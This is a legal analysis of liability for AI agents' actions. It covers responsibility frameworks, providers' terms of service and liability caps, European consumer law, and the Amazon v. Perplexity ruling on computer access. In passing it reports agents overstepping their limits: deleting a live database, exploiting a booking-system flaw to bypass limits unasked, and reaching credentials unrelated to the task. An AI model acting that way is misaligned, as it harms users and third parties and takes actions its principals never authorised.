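A single owner is easier for an outsider to deal with, because the supplier would not have to find out which company wrote the harness before complaining. The disadvantage is that the owner may be the party least able to prevent the error, particularly with a hosted agent whose guardrails it cannot inspect or change. The control objectives also give providers duties, but a duty to maintain a control is weaker than accountability for the result.

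OpenAI takes the same position as the Alliance in its August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*. It says that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome", even when a provider runs the platform and the harness. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI sells agents to the businesses it is addressing. By the same standard, though, OpenAI would be responsible for the July intrusion into Hugging Face, because it had itself deployed the agents involved.

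### Where local agents fit

The coalition's matrix has no column for a user's own laptop or server. Its appendices describe finished software, several kinds of platform, and infrastructure services, which they define as AI that an organization manages on cloud infrastructure. Microsoft's AI model has the same three types of service and the same gap, although Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training page on the ordinary cloud version, describes an organization that runs everything on its own premises as "100 percent responsible" for security.

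One can extend the coalition's infrastructure column to a fully local agent by assigning the hardware to the customer as well. Chuvala does something similar, adding a row for models that run from downloaded weights, with "You" as the accountable party for the platform. He notes that Anthropic does not offer its models this way. It is less clear who is accountable for the model itself, for example when a downloaded model misreads "tidy" as "delete". The coalition's infrastructure appendix gives the customer full accountability for the model's behavior. But the coalition's table for the prompt example leaves the model's built-in guardrails with the model provider even on raw infrastructure, and another appendix makes the model provider accountable for that layer without exception.

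Split agents fit the framework less well. The coalition lists "Anthropic Claude" as finished software, which it defines as a service whose provider manages everything from the infrastructure to the application. That definition fits Claude in a browser but not Claude Code in a local session. The framework allows different components to belong to different columns, so one could assign the model to the provider and the laptop to the operator. But it doesn't specify who is accountable for a command that the model generated and the laptop ran.

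OpenAI's guide is more useful here because it separates agents by where the harness runs. When the harness runs on a business's own device and calls a remote model, the business controls the environment where commands run, and the model provider operates the model and processes the data sent to it. When OpenAI or another provider runs the harness but the commands pass through a connector on the business's machines, each side is responsible for the components it operates. The business therefore remains responsible for the connector, even when a remote agent sends the request.

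That would make the operator in the split arrangement responsible for much of the customer-list deletion, since it happened in an environment the operator controlled. Anthropic gives a technical reason for focusing on the environment in its submission to NIST, where it argues that the harness and the environment, not the model, determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong. The same model failure does far less damage inside a sealed-off folder with few permissions than with access to a whole disk and a store of passwords.

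This argument accounts well for the size of a loss but less well for its cause. The operator decided how much the agent could access, but did not make the model misunderstand the task. The operator may also run the harness, but in Claude Code's case Anthropic wrote it and chose its default settings. A table that assigns responsibility only by who runs each component leaves out the influence of whoever designed that component.

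### Whether the tables bind anyone

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework defines who is accountable and what evidence would show it, but explicitly leaves consequences, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and an organization's own policies. It is also not a formal technical standard. AWS's and Microsoft's tables likewise explain how provider and customer divide security tasks, and by themselves they give nobody a right to compensation.

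The parties could give a table legal force by writing it into their contract, as the coalition recommends, and some terms of service already refer to shared responsibility. A regulator could also require companies to follow it. A court deciding whether a company had been careless could treat a widely used table as evidence of what careful companies do, without being obliged to follow it. An operator that ignored a task every framework assigned to it, such as limiting the agent's login, would then find it harder to defend itself, as would a provider that neglected its own tasks.

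Broader statements are unlikely to help much. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility of model developers, deployers and users. All three could agree with that after an accident and still disagree about who should pay for the damage.

Like a contract, a responsibility table agreed between the operator and its providers cannot take away an outsider's claim, such as the supplier's. The parties may also ignore the table in practice. Every model described here makes the customer responsible for managing access, and the deletion was carried out with PocketOS's token, but Railway did the recovery work.

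## Can terms of service make the user bear the loss?

A provider's terms of service are a contract, unlike a responsibility table, and nearly everyone who runs a commercial agent has accepted one. The large AI companies use these terms to make the user responsible for what the agent does and to limit their own liability, usually to a year's fees or less. Courts will probably enforce such terms in most cases between a US business and its provider, but the terms are harder to enforce against consumers in Europe.

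### Anthropic's "all Actions"

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, the user is "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". The terms define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, based on the user's inputs, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems.

The terms make no exception for actions the user never asked for. An operator in PocketOS's position, whose agent deleted a database while doing something else, could argue that the deletion was not an Action because it was neither on the operator's behalf nor based on the operator's inputs. This argument is weak, because the user also accepts that Actions may contain errors or may not "operate as you intended". The user also promises to have every permission the agent needs, and must not use Actions to enter a system without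 authorization. A user whose agent does so may therefore have broken the contract too.

Under its terms, Anthropic provides the service "as is" and excludes liability for damages of every kind, including those caused by its own negligence. The terms also limit its total liability to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. This limit would be unnecessary if the exclusion always held, so it is best understood as a fallback in case a court rejects the exclusion. The user also agrees to indemnify Anthropic, without limit, for losses and legal fees arising from the use of the service or its Actions.

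None of this depends on where the agent runs. As of 5 December 2026, Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work, through those plans. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover the same two agents when a customer uses them through a Team or Enterprise plan or through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model. A programmer on a Pro plan has the same contract whether Claude Code runs on a laptop or in Anthropic's cloud. The only adjustment for installed software is that an open-source component's own licence prevails for that component.

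Using a single contract for hosted and local agents is simple, but it makes the user responsible for "all Actions" even in the cloud, where Anthropic sets more of the limits.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI reached a similar position in stages. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, make US consumers responsible for their inputs and the model's outputs but do not mention an agent's actions. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same text in October in *AI Model Training Data Use*. The rules for agents are in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which supplement the *Terms of Use* and prevail if the two conflict. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the section on agents to 30 September.

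That section covers "dots", an OpenAI feature that acts for the user, and related agentic features. The user is responsible for the actions these features take, the content they share and the purchases they make. The user must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. A user who let an agent delete records and never checked its work would therefore be responsible for the result and might also have breached the contract.

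OpenAI treats local software the same way Anthropic does. Since June 2026, its Service terms have included a section on programs that customers install on their own machines or private clouds. OpenAI counts these programs as part of its services, and the same disclaimers and liability limits apply to them.

Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents should owe their users, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of 19 April 2026. It classed all four as "implicit risk allocation" because each company moved risk to the user without accepting any duty of loyalty. Paying for a better plan made no material difference. The project also notes that a company building an agent on one of these models could promise its own customers more than the model provider does.

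Two of the four sets of terms have changed since then. OpenAI's new section makes the user's responsibility more explicit. Grok's users now contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October. Loyal Agents examined the earlier version, xAI's *Terms of Service*, which prohibited "taking unauthorized actions on behalf of others" and using the service for high-stakes automated decisions.

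Google's general terms, dated May 2024, apply to Gemini and limit Google's liability to $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. According to ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap and Exclusions*, the limit does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's and OpenAI's US consumer terms have no such exception and rely on a general statement that their limits apply as far as the law permits.

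### A $60,000 loss and $240 in fees

Suppose the operator in the customer-list example has paid $20 a month for one year, or $240 in total. Under Google's formula, the provider would owe at most $240, because that is more than $200. The operator's own loss was $60,000, so it would recover at most 0.4% of that and bear at least $59,760. This limit can apply to a business, because Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms require Business Edition customers to accept Google's general terms.

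The other contracts give much the same result:

| Terms | Limit on the provider's liability | Most this operator could recover | Left with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | $59,880 |
| Anthropic, commercial | 12 months' fees | $240 | $59,760 |
| OpenAI, US consumer | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | $59,760 |
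| Google, general | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 | $59,760 |
| xAI, consumer (April 2026, since replaced) | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | $59,760 |

The operator might not recover even that much. It would first need a valid claim, which is hard to establish when the provider has disclaimed every warranty. OpenAI also excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. The operator lost a list and the sales that depended on it, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the whole $60,000. The operator could reply that the cost of rebuilding the list is a direct loss. That argument is reasonable, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover at most $240.

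OpenAI's US terms also send most disputes to individual arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account, and they prohibit class actions. Small claims courts remain available. The class action ban matters more than usual here because thousands of customers with claims of $240 each cannot combine them into a case worth bringing.

Some limit on liability is reasonable, because a company that charges $20 a month does not know whether its agent is handling a shopping list or the only copy of a firm's accounts. The operator does know, and can make a backup. Without a limit, the provider would have to charge everyone for the risk created by the customers with the most to lose. These reasons do not show that six months' fees is the right limit. At $120 per accident, liability to customers gives the provider almost no financial reason to make the agent safer, although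 concern for its reputation may.

### Business contracts and open-source licences

Business terms are more balanced in form. Anthropic's commercial terms generally limit each side's liability to the other to 12 months' fees, and they exclude lost profits and lost data for both. The limit depends on how much the customer spends rather than how much damage the agent can do, and it has no minimum, so a customer whose agent deletes something in the first week may be entitled to almost nothing. A company that spends $500,000 a year on Claude would have a limit well above $60,000, although it would still have to show that its loss was direct.

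Anthropic also indemnifies commercial customers, but only against claims that their paid use of the service infringes intellectual property. OpenAI's indemnity for the output of its API and business products is similarly narrow, and it does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Neither indemnity would cover the loss from a deleted database or a mistaken order.

In return, commercial customers must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks certain Anthropic rules. This is narrower than the consumer indemnity, which covers any use. A freelancer on a US Pro plan therefore promises Anthropic more protection than a company on a Team plan does.

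The commercial indemnity extends to the inputs of the customer's own users. If a startup sells an agent that runs on Claude through the API, the startup is the customer and is responsible for what its users type. That gives it a good reason to put a similar clause in its own terms. *Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm* describes a common pattern in which model providers' conditions pass through the companies that build on their models to the people who use the resulting products. OpenAI also made business customers responsible for their end users' activities in a 2025 version of its services agreement, which it has since updated.

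OpenClaw has no subscription contract. Its developers publish it under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that lets anyone use and change the software. The licence disclaims all warranties and excludes all liability rather than capping it. But it imposes few obligations on users, who do not agree to indemnify the developers or supervise the agent.

Most OpenClaw users still have a contract with the company that supplies the model. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of consumer-plan logins in outside agents and urged people to switch to API keys. API keys now come under the commercial terms, which Anthropic describes as "not for consumer use", but a UK version of its *Consumer Terms of Service*, which took effect in May 2025 and has since been replaced, covered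 API keys that individuals used.

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to book gym classes may thus have accepted a contract written for companies. They may still have consumer rights in the UK and the EU, because those rights depend mainly on the person's purpose, and a label in the contract does not remove them.

An operator who runs a fully local agent may have no contract except open licences, and therefore nothing to recover under them. A contract with OpenAI would let this operator recover at most $240 more of a $60,000 loss.

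### The services on which agents act

An agent usually works inside another company's service, so that company's terms matter as well as those of the agent's provider. These companies have begun to write terms about agents.

As of 2026 they do not all take the same approach. Docker, whose software developers use to package and run programs, disclaims responsibility for agents' actions and requires the customer to indemnify it. The bank Chase and the retailer Target hold customers responsible for what their agents do. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, writes of shared responsibility, a phrase that leaves plenty to argue about after an accident. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, keeps liability for defects and gross negligence, so a company can evidently offer software for agents without disclaiming everything. (Amazon's terms for shoppers raise the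 separate question of whether an outside agent may use the site at all.)

One person can carry the same risk under several of these contracts. Suppose an OpenAI agent orders the wrong television from Target and pays from a Chase account. OpenAI holds the user responsible for the purchase and tells them to raise any error with the bank or payment provider. Chase and Target also hold the user responsible for the agent. Each contract is between the user and one company, so the contracts do not conflict, and the user cannot defend against Target's claim by pointing to a failure at OpenAI.

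The shop's ordinary returns policy would probably solve the problem for a television, but it would not help with a non-refundable flight or a deleted database. An operator in PocketOS's position might be responsible for the agent under one contract and, under another with its cloud host, for everything done with its access token. Anthropic's consumer terms also disclaim responsibility for losses from third-party services and integrations.

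In the customer-list example, the supplier has no term about mistaken instructions. If it had one like Target's, the supplier could claim its $40,000 from the operator under their contract without proving that anyone was careless.

### The same terms in the UK and the EU

In Europe the same companies offer consumers better terms. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland keeps the "all Actions" clause and still limits Anthropic's liability to six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater. But it does not require the user to indemnify Anthropic, although the heading of the liability section still mentions an indemnity. Anthropic also accepts that it cannot exclude liability where the law forbids it, including liability for breaching a consumer's right to a service of satisfactory quality that is fit for its purpose.

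In the UK version of its terms, Anthropic goes further and accepts responsibility for loss that foreseeably results from its negligence or its breach of the terms. It then limits its total liability to six months' fees or £100, whichever is greater, "except as otherwise set out in this Section 10". The section number is probably a mistake, because section 10 covers ownership of the service and the liability clauses are in section 11. If so, a UK consumer could argue that the promise to pay for foreseeable loss is one of the exceptions and therefore has no limit. Anthropic would presumably answer that the limit would then apply to almost nothing. The EEA version avoids the problem because its limit refers only to a specific list of exceptions.

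OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, are more generous. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, accepts responsibility for loss that it causes by breaking the terms or that was reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted them, and sets no monetary limit for consumers. Losing data to an agent's mistake looks foreseeable, because OpenAI warns in its US terms that content may be lost or altered. However, the Service terms are also part of the European contract, so a European consumer is still responsible for the agent's actions. It is hard to predict how a court would reconcile OpenAI's responsibility for foreseeable loss with the user's responsibility for the actions that caused it.

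Small businesses get little of this protection. OpenAI's addendum for business use restores the limit of 12 months' fees or $100, the exclusion of lost profits and data, the indemnity and California law. Anthropic's UK and EEA consumer terms prohibit commercial use and exclude business losses. If the operator in the customer-list example were in Manchester, it would be in nearly the same position as in Ohio. It might invoke the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which requires many exclusions in standard business terms to be reasonable, but a clause choosing California law makes that harder.

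Consumers can challenge the terms themselves. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that an EU consumer would have accepted in November 2025 for six AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. Every provider made the user liable for outputs as well as inputs, and none explained how the user was supposed to control the outputs.

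Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the consumer did not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. Pandit and colleagues argue that the six contracts contain potentially unfair terms, because an output depends on the provider's model and hidden instructions as well as on what the user typed. This is a legal argument, not a ruling. Their finding that no provider accepted liability for outputs is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current European promise about foreseeable loss.

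The argument that the "all Actions" clause is unfair should be stronger for a consumer who uses a hosted agent, because they must answer for every action but cannot inspect the model or most of the harness. Someone who runs Claude Code on their own laptop and turns off the approval prompts had a real chance to prevent the damage, so a court that considered how much control the user had could find the same clause acceptable.

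Other laws protect consumers more directly. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives them a remedy if a trader's digital content damages their device or other digital content and the trader could have prevented the damage with reasonable care. The EU's PLD, which will apply from 9 December 2026, does not allow companies to use a contract to exclude their liability under it.

### Gross negligence, and people who never agreed

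California law governs the US consumer terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it also limits how far those terms can shift losses to the user. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a child's death at a summer camp, the state's Supreme Court held that a signed release could not cover future gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), it held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

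These exceptions are narrow. A single incident in which an agent misunderstands "tidy" as "delete" is unlikely to be evidence of gross negligence. A provider that knew its agent regularly deleted live databases, and kept selling it without a warning or a fix, would be more likely to be held liable. The operator would need evidence of what the provider knew, and the provider holds most of that evidence.

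The supplier in the customer-list example never accepted the agent provider's terms, so it does not need an exception to them. If it can show that the provider is legally responsible for its $40,000 loss, it can claim the full amount, regardless of the liability limit in those terms.

The operator may still end up paying. Under Anthropic's US consumer terms, Anthropic could ask the operator to reimburse the $40,000 and its legal fees. The operator would then bear that amount and its own loss, minus the $120 that Anthropic might owe it. That comes to $99,880 of the combined $100,000, excluding legal fees.

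This is the worst case for the operator, and two things could prevent it. California courts have been reluctant to read a generally worded indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence, so the operator could argue that it never agreed to pay for Anthropic's mistakes. The operator may also be unable to pay. If the small business has already failed because it lost its customer list, Anthropic would have to pay the supplier and could not recover the money.

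## Who counts as having acted, the user or the provider?

A contract can make the user responsible for an agent's actions without settling whether the user or the provider acted. A court applying an anti-hacking law has to decide who accessed the computer, because these laws prohibit unauthorized access. The leading American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that when a shopper sends Perplexity's agent to Amazon's website, the shopper is probably the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity won largely because its agent acts from the shopper's machine.

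### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. It runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent that the court called the Assistant. The Assistant is a split agent because it takes its instructions from Perplexity's servers.

Suppose a shopper who has signed in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a kettle. Comet requests a page, and Amazon's servers send it to the shopper's computer. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular kettle. The Assistant clicks, Comet sends the resulting request to Amazon, and the cycle repeats until checkout. The Assistant therefore needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions. *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes the court as saying that the Assistant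 "cannot operate wholly independently".

Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, Amazon's expert conceded in the district court that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity".

Perplexity knew that Amazon did not want its agent in the store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity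 released an update within 24 hours to evade it. Amazon also sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter.

### The injunction and the reversal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking statute, and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). For the CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond its authorization, and obtained information. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

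On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The judge found that Amazon had probably not authorized Perplexity's access, and that the shoppers' permission did not change this, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

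At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. One possibility, according to a news report carried by the investor site Stockopedia, was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. That analogy favors Amazon, but in August the three-judge panel, which included Tung, ruled for Perplexity and cancelled the injunction.

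The panel found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicates directly with Amazon's servers, as the digital-rights group EFF had also argued in a brief to the court. The panel then considered whether Perplexity uses the Assistant as a tool to access Amazon. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of it. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this intentionally, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", it wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user therefore accesses Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

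The argument about tools rules out the Assistant as the one who accessed Amazon, but it does not establish whether the user or Perplexity was using the Assistant. A company can be a "person" under the definition the panel cited, so the definition does not exclude Perplexity. The earlier finding about whose computer contacted Amazon is the basis for distinguishing between the user and Perplexity.

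The California claim failed for the same reason, although the CDAFA also covers anyone who causes a computer "to be accessed". This wording should have helped Amazon more than it did, because an instruction to press the "buy" button seems to cause a request to Amazon. The panel answered briefly that the focus is still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user. California courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state law. They may soon have to interpret similar words in LASST's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI has no customer to whom it could attribute the access.

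The panel also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### Two earlier cases and the rule of lenity

The biggest obstacle for Perplexity was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power's service logged in to Facebook with credentials that users had willingly shared, and it continued to do so after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held this was unauthorized access because a website may revoke a third party's access even when its users consent. Amazon's complaint about Comet followed the same pattern.

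The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had mostly discussed authorization. That court had assumed, without examining the point at length, that Power accessed Facebook's servers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

*Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision, was more useful to Perplexity. It concerned a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers, and the court held that the extension was not accessing Meta's servers. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively. But with both BrandTotal's extension and Comet, the company's own servers did not contact the website.

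| Product | Computer that contacted the site | Who chose the actions on the site | Did the company "access" the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrandTotal's extension (2022) | User's | User; the extension copied data already received | No |
| Comet (2026) | User's | Perplexity's servers, for a task the user set | Probably not |
| Power's service (2016) | Power's | Power, with users' permission | Yes, though the court largely assumed it |
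| Browser in a provider's cloud | Provider's | Provider's model, for a task the user set | The panel did not decide |

The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The rule applies even in a civil case like Amazon's because the same CFAA wording governs both civil and criminal cases. The panel worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, the shoppers who helped it might be criminals too. It thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that for people who use a browser to shop.

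McCarthy welcomes the decision but notes that it did not overrule *Power Ventures*, although some critics of the older case had hoped it would. A provider whose servers connect directly to a website still has to take both rulings into account.

### The same purchase from a cloud browser

If the shopper buys the kettle through a hosted agent, such as the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the model can read the same pages and choose the same clicks. But Amazon sends its pages to the provider's computer, and the requests to add the kettle to the cart and pay for it come from that computer, even if the shopper's laptop is closed.

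The answer to the panel's first question would then be the opposite, because the provider communicates directly with Amazon's servers. The facts would look much more like those of *Power Ventures*. If Amazon had already told the provider to stay out, the shopper's permission would be a weak defense. Without such a warning, the provider would be safer, because the decision in *Power Ventures* depended on what the company did after Facebook had objected.

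Some of the reasoning about locally run agents also applies to hosted ones. The agent is still a tool, the shopper still chose the task, and the concern about criminalizing shoppers is just as strong. The provider could also argue that it only rents the shopper a browser. That argument has some force, because if owning the computer were enough to count as accessing a website, AWS would be accessing every website its customers' servers visit.

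A hosted agent's provider, however, not only rents out a computer but also runs the model and the harness that choose each request. Because it both connects directly to the site and controls the individual steps, it is much more plausibly the person who accessed the site. The panel left this possibility open because, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, it declined to decide whether a developer with a different degree of control over its agent might itself access a website. Amazon would still have to prove the $5,000 loss and the other parts of its claim.

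The reasoning is easier to apply to other split agents. If OpenAI runs the harness but a business's laptop carries out the commands, requests to outside websites come from the laptop, so under the August ruling the business would probably be the one accessing those websites. The reasoning is even easier to apply to a fully local agent, because no provider's server is involved.

### Access that nobody intended

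The CFAA also requires intent. Perplexity argued that any intent to enter password-protected areas, such as the checkout page, belonged to the user, because the Assistant was following the user's directions. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel did not have to answer because its finding on access decided the appeal.

Intent is simple when a shopper asks an agent for a kettle, because the shopper wants the agent to enter Amazon. It is harder to establish when the agent does something its user did not request. In the gym incident, Andrew's agent used a flaw in the booking system to get past the booking limit, apparently without his asking it to. If the agent is only a tool, its "decision" to exploit the flaw cannot count as intent. Andrew meant to use the booking system but may not have meant to get around its limits, and the model's provider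 had never heard of the gym. If this had happened in California, perhaps nobody would have had the intent the CFAA requires.

That gap is reasonable in a criminal law, since people should not go to prison for what their software unexpectedly did. It is less satisfactory for the person who suffered the loss, and it means the CFAA is better suited to disputes over unwanted agents than to accidents.

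The CFAA would probably not help the supplier in the customer-list example either. The agent used a valid login, and the supplier allowed the operator to place orders with it. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use part of a system does not break the CFAA by using it for an improper purpose. That reasoning should also cover an honest mistake. The supplier's $40,000 claim would therefore have to rest on another area of law, wherever the agent ran. That might change if the supplier had expressly told the agent's provider to keep out. A hosted agent that kept placing orders would raise the *Power Ventures* problem, while a split agent like Comet probably would not.

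### Servers that give instructions

Amazon mainly objected that Perplexity's servers play an active role, because they direct what the Assistant does inside customers' accounts. Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser features, such as filling in a saved address. This comparison understates Perplexity's role, because autofill enters information that the user has already chosen to save, while Perplexity's servers determine which page to open and which button to press.

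Amazon therefore has the better account of who controls the individual steps, but the word "accesses" weakens its argument. If access means entry, a company can direct someone else's browser around a website without itself entering the website. This reading fits a law against break-ins, but it becomes less plausible as the user does less. A shopper who watches the Assistant compare kettles is plainly using a tool, but it is harder to say that a shopper enters Amazon each week after telling an agent in January to keep the kitchen stocked and never checking on it again.

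On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel had departed from precedent by failing to defer to the district court's findings of fact, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon also argued that website owners are best placed to guard against the unintended consequences of agents entering their systems. The PocketOS and gym cases suggest that this argument has some merit, but owners can build checks into their systems without relying on a criminal statute. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused the request on 10 September.

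Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises a different difficulty in comments published with McCarthy's article. Courts have long struggled to say who takes the legally significant action online, and have answered inconsistently. Goldman mentions two older disputes that suggest opposite answers.

In *Cablevision*, a company offered a video recorder as an online service and stored the recordings remotely. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. *Cablevision* was a copyright case, so it does not control the meaning of "access" under the CFAA. It is still the best available support for a provider whose agent runs in the cloud, because the court treated the user as the one who acted even though the company's machines did the copying.

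*Ticketmaster v. RMG*, from 2007, is less encouraging for providers. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets. The brokers ran it, and RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. If the August reasoning had applied, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue the brokers instead. But Goldman also considers the possibility that RMG's defeat suggests Amazon could still beat Perplexity on other grounds.

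One way to reconcile the cases is to treat a provider as the actor once it helps too much. Goldman warns that this line is "undefined and currently invisible", so outcomes would vary and defendants would spend heavily to find out whether they had crossed it. A provider that relays requests through its own addresses, as RMG did, at least puts its computers in direct contact with the website. Comet's design avoids that contact, although Perplexity allegedly updated Comet to evade Amazon's barrier, a purpose similar to that of RMG's relays.

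### What the ruling leaves to the user

If the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon, the shopper may also be liable for it. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring computer-access claims against Perplexity's users. That would be awkward, because the panel invoked lenity partly to protect those users from criminal liability.

For ordinary shopping, the risk to users under the CFAA seems small. Shoppers may enter their own Amazon accounts, and *Van Buren* makes it hard to treat breaking a website's rules as a computer crime. A breach-of-contract claim is the more realistic risk. The panel wrote in a footnote that its decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. A shopper who sends an agent might therefore breach those terms without violating the CFAA.

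Amazon has already relied on those terms against another agent. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Shoppers who used Muse saw a message that an unauthorized agent's continued access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The message was about Meta's product but referred to the customer's contract. Suing thousands of shoppers would be expensive and unpopular, so Amazon is more likely to block agents or restrict accounts.

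Providers also remain exposed to liability. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists several other possible claims, including interference with Amazon's property or contracts, and breach of the federal law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

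The earlier dispute in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows how much these other claims can matter. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit ruled that collecting public data from a website was not unauthorized access under the CFAA. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the parties settled on a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

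Amazon may be attempting something similar in its lawsuit against Perplexity, which continued in the district court because the August decision concerned only a preliminary injunction. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The panel predicted that Amazon was unlikely to succeed based on the evidence it had in August. The new allegation could undermine that evidence if it is proven and concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon.

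### A reason to act through the user's device

In response to the ruling, WSGR Data Advisor advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. Ropes & Gray similarly says that designs in which the user's device contacts the website are less likely to raise problems under the CFAA.

This advice is sensible for a provider, but it favors a design that may be riskier for the user. An agent on someone's laptop may find credentials that have nothing to do with its task, as PocketOS's agent did, while ChatGPT Work's cloud browser starts without the user's saved passwords. Moving the browser onto the user's machine to reduce the provider's legal risk could therefore increase the damage from a single mistake. It would also make it harder for the website to distinguish the agent from an ordinary customer.

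The incentive to run agents locally is limited. The ruling covers one statute and its California counterpart, and a provider that acts through the user's device can still face contract and tort claims. Cloud agents also have commercial advantages, such as continuing to work when the user's computer is off. Their providers can reduce the legal risk by identifying their agents openly and keeping them off websites that refuse them, which is roughly what Amazon asked of Perplexity and Meta. They would then lose access to the largest shops, though, while a local browser may let them keep it.

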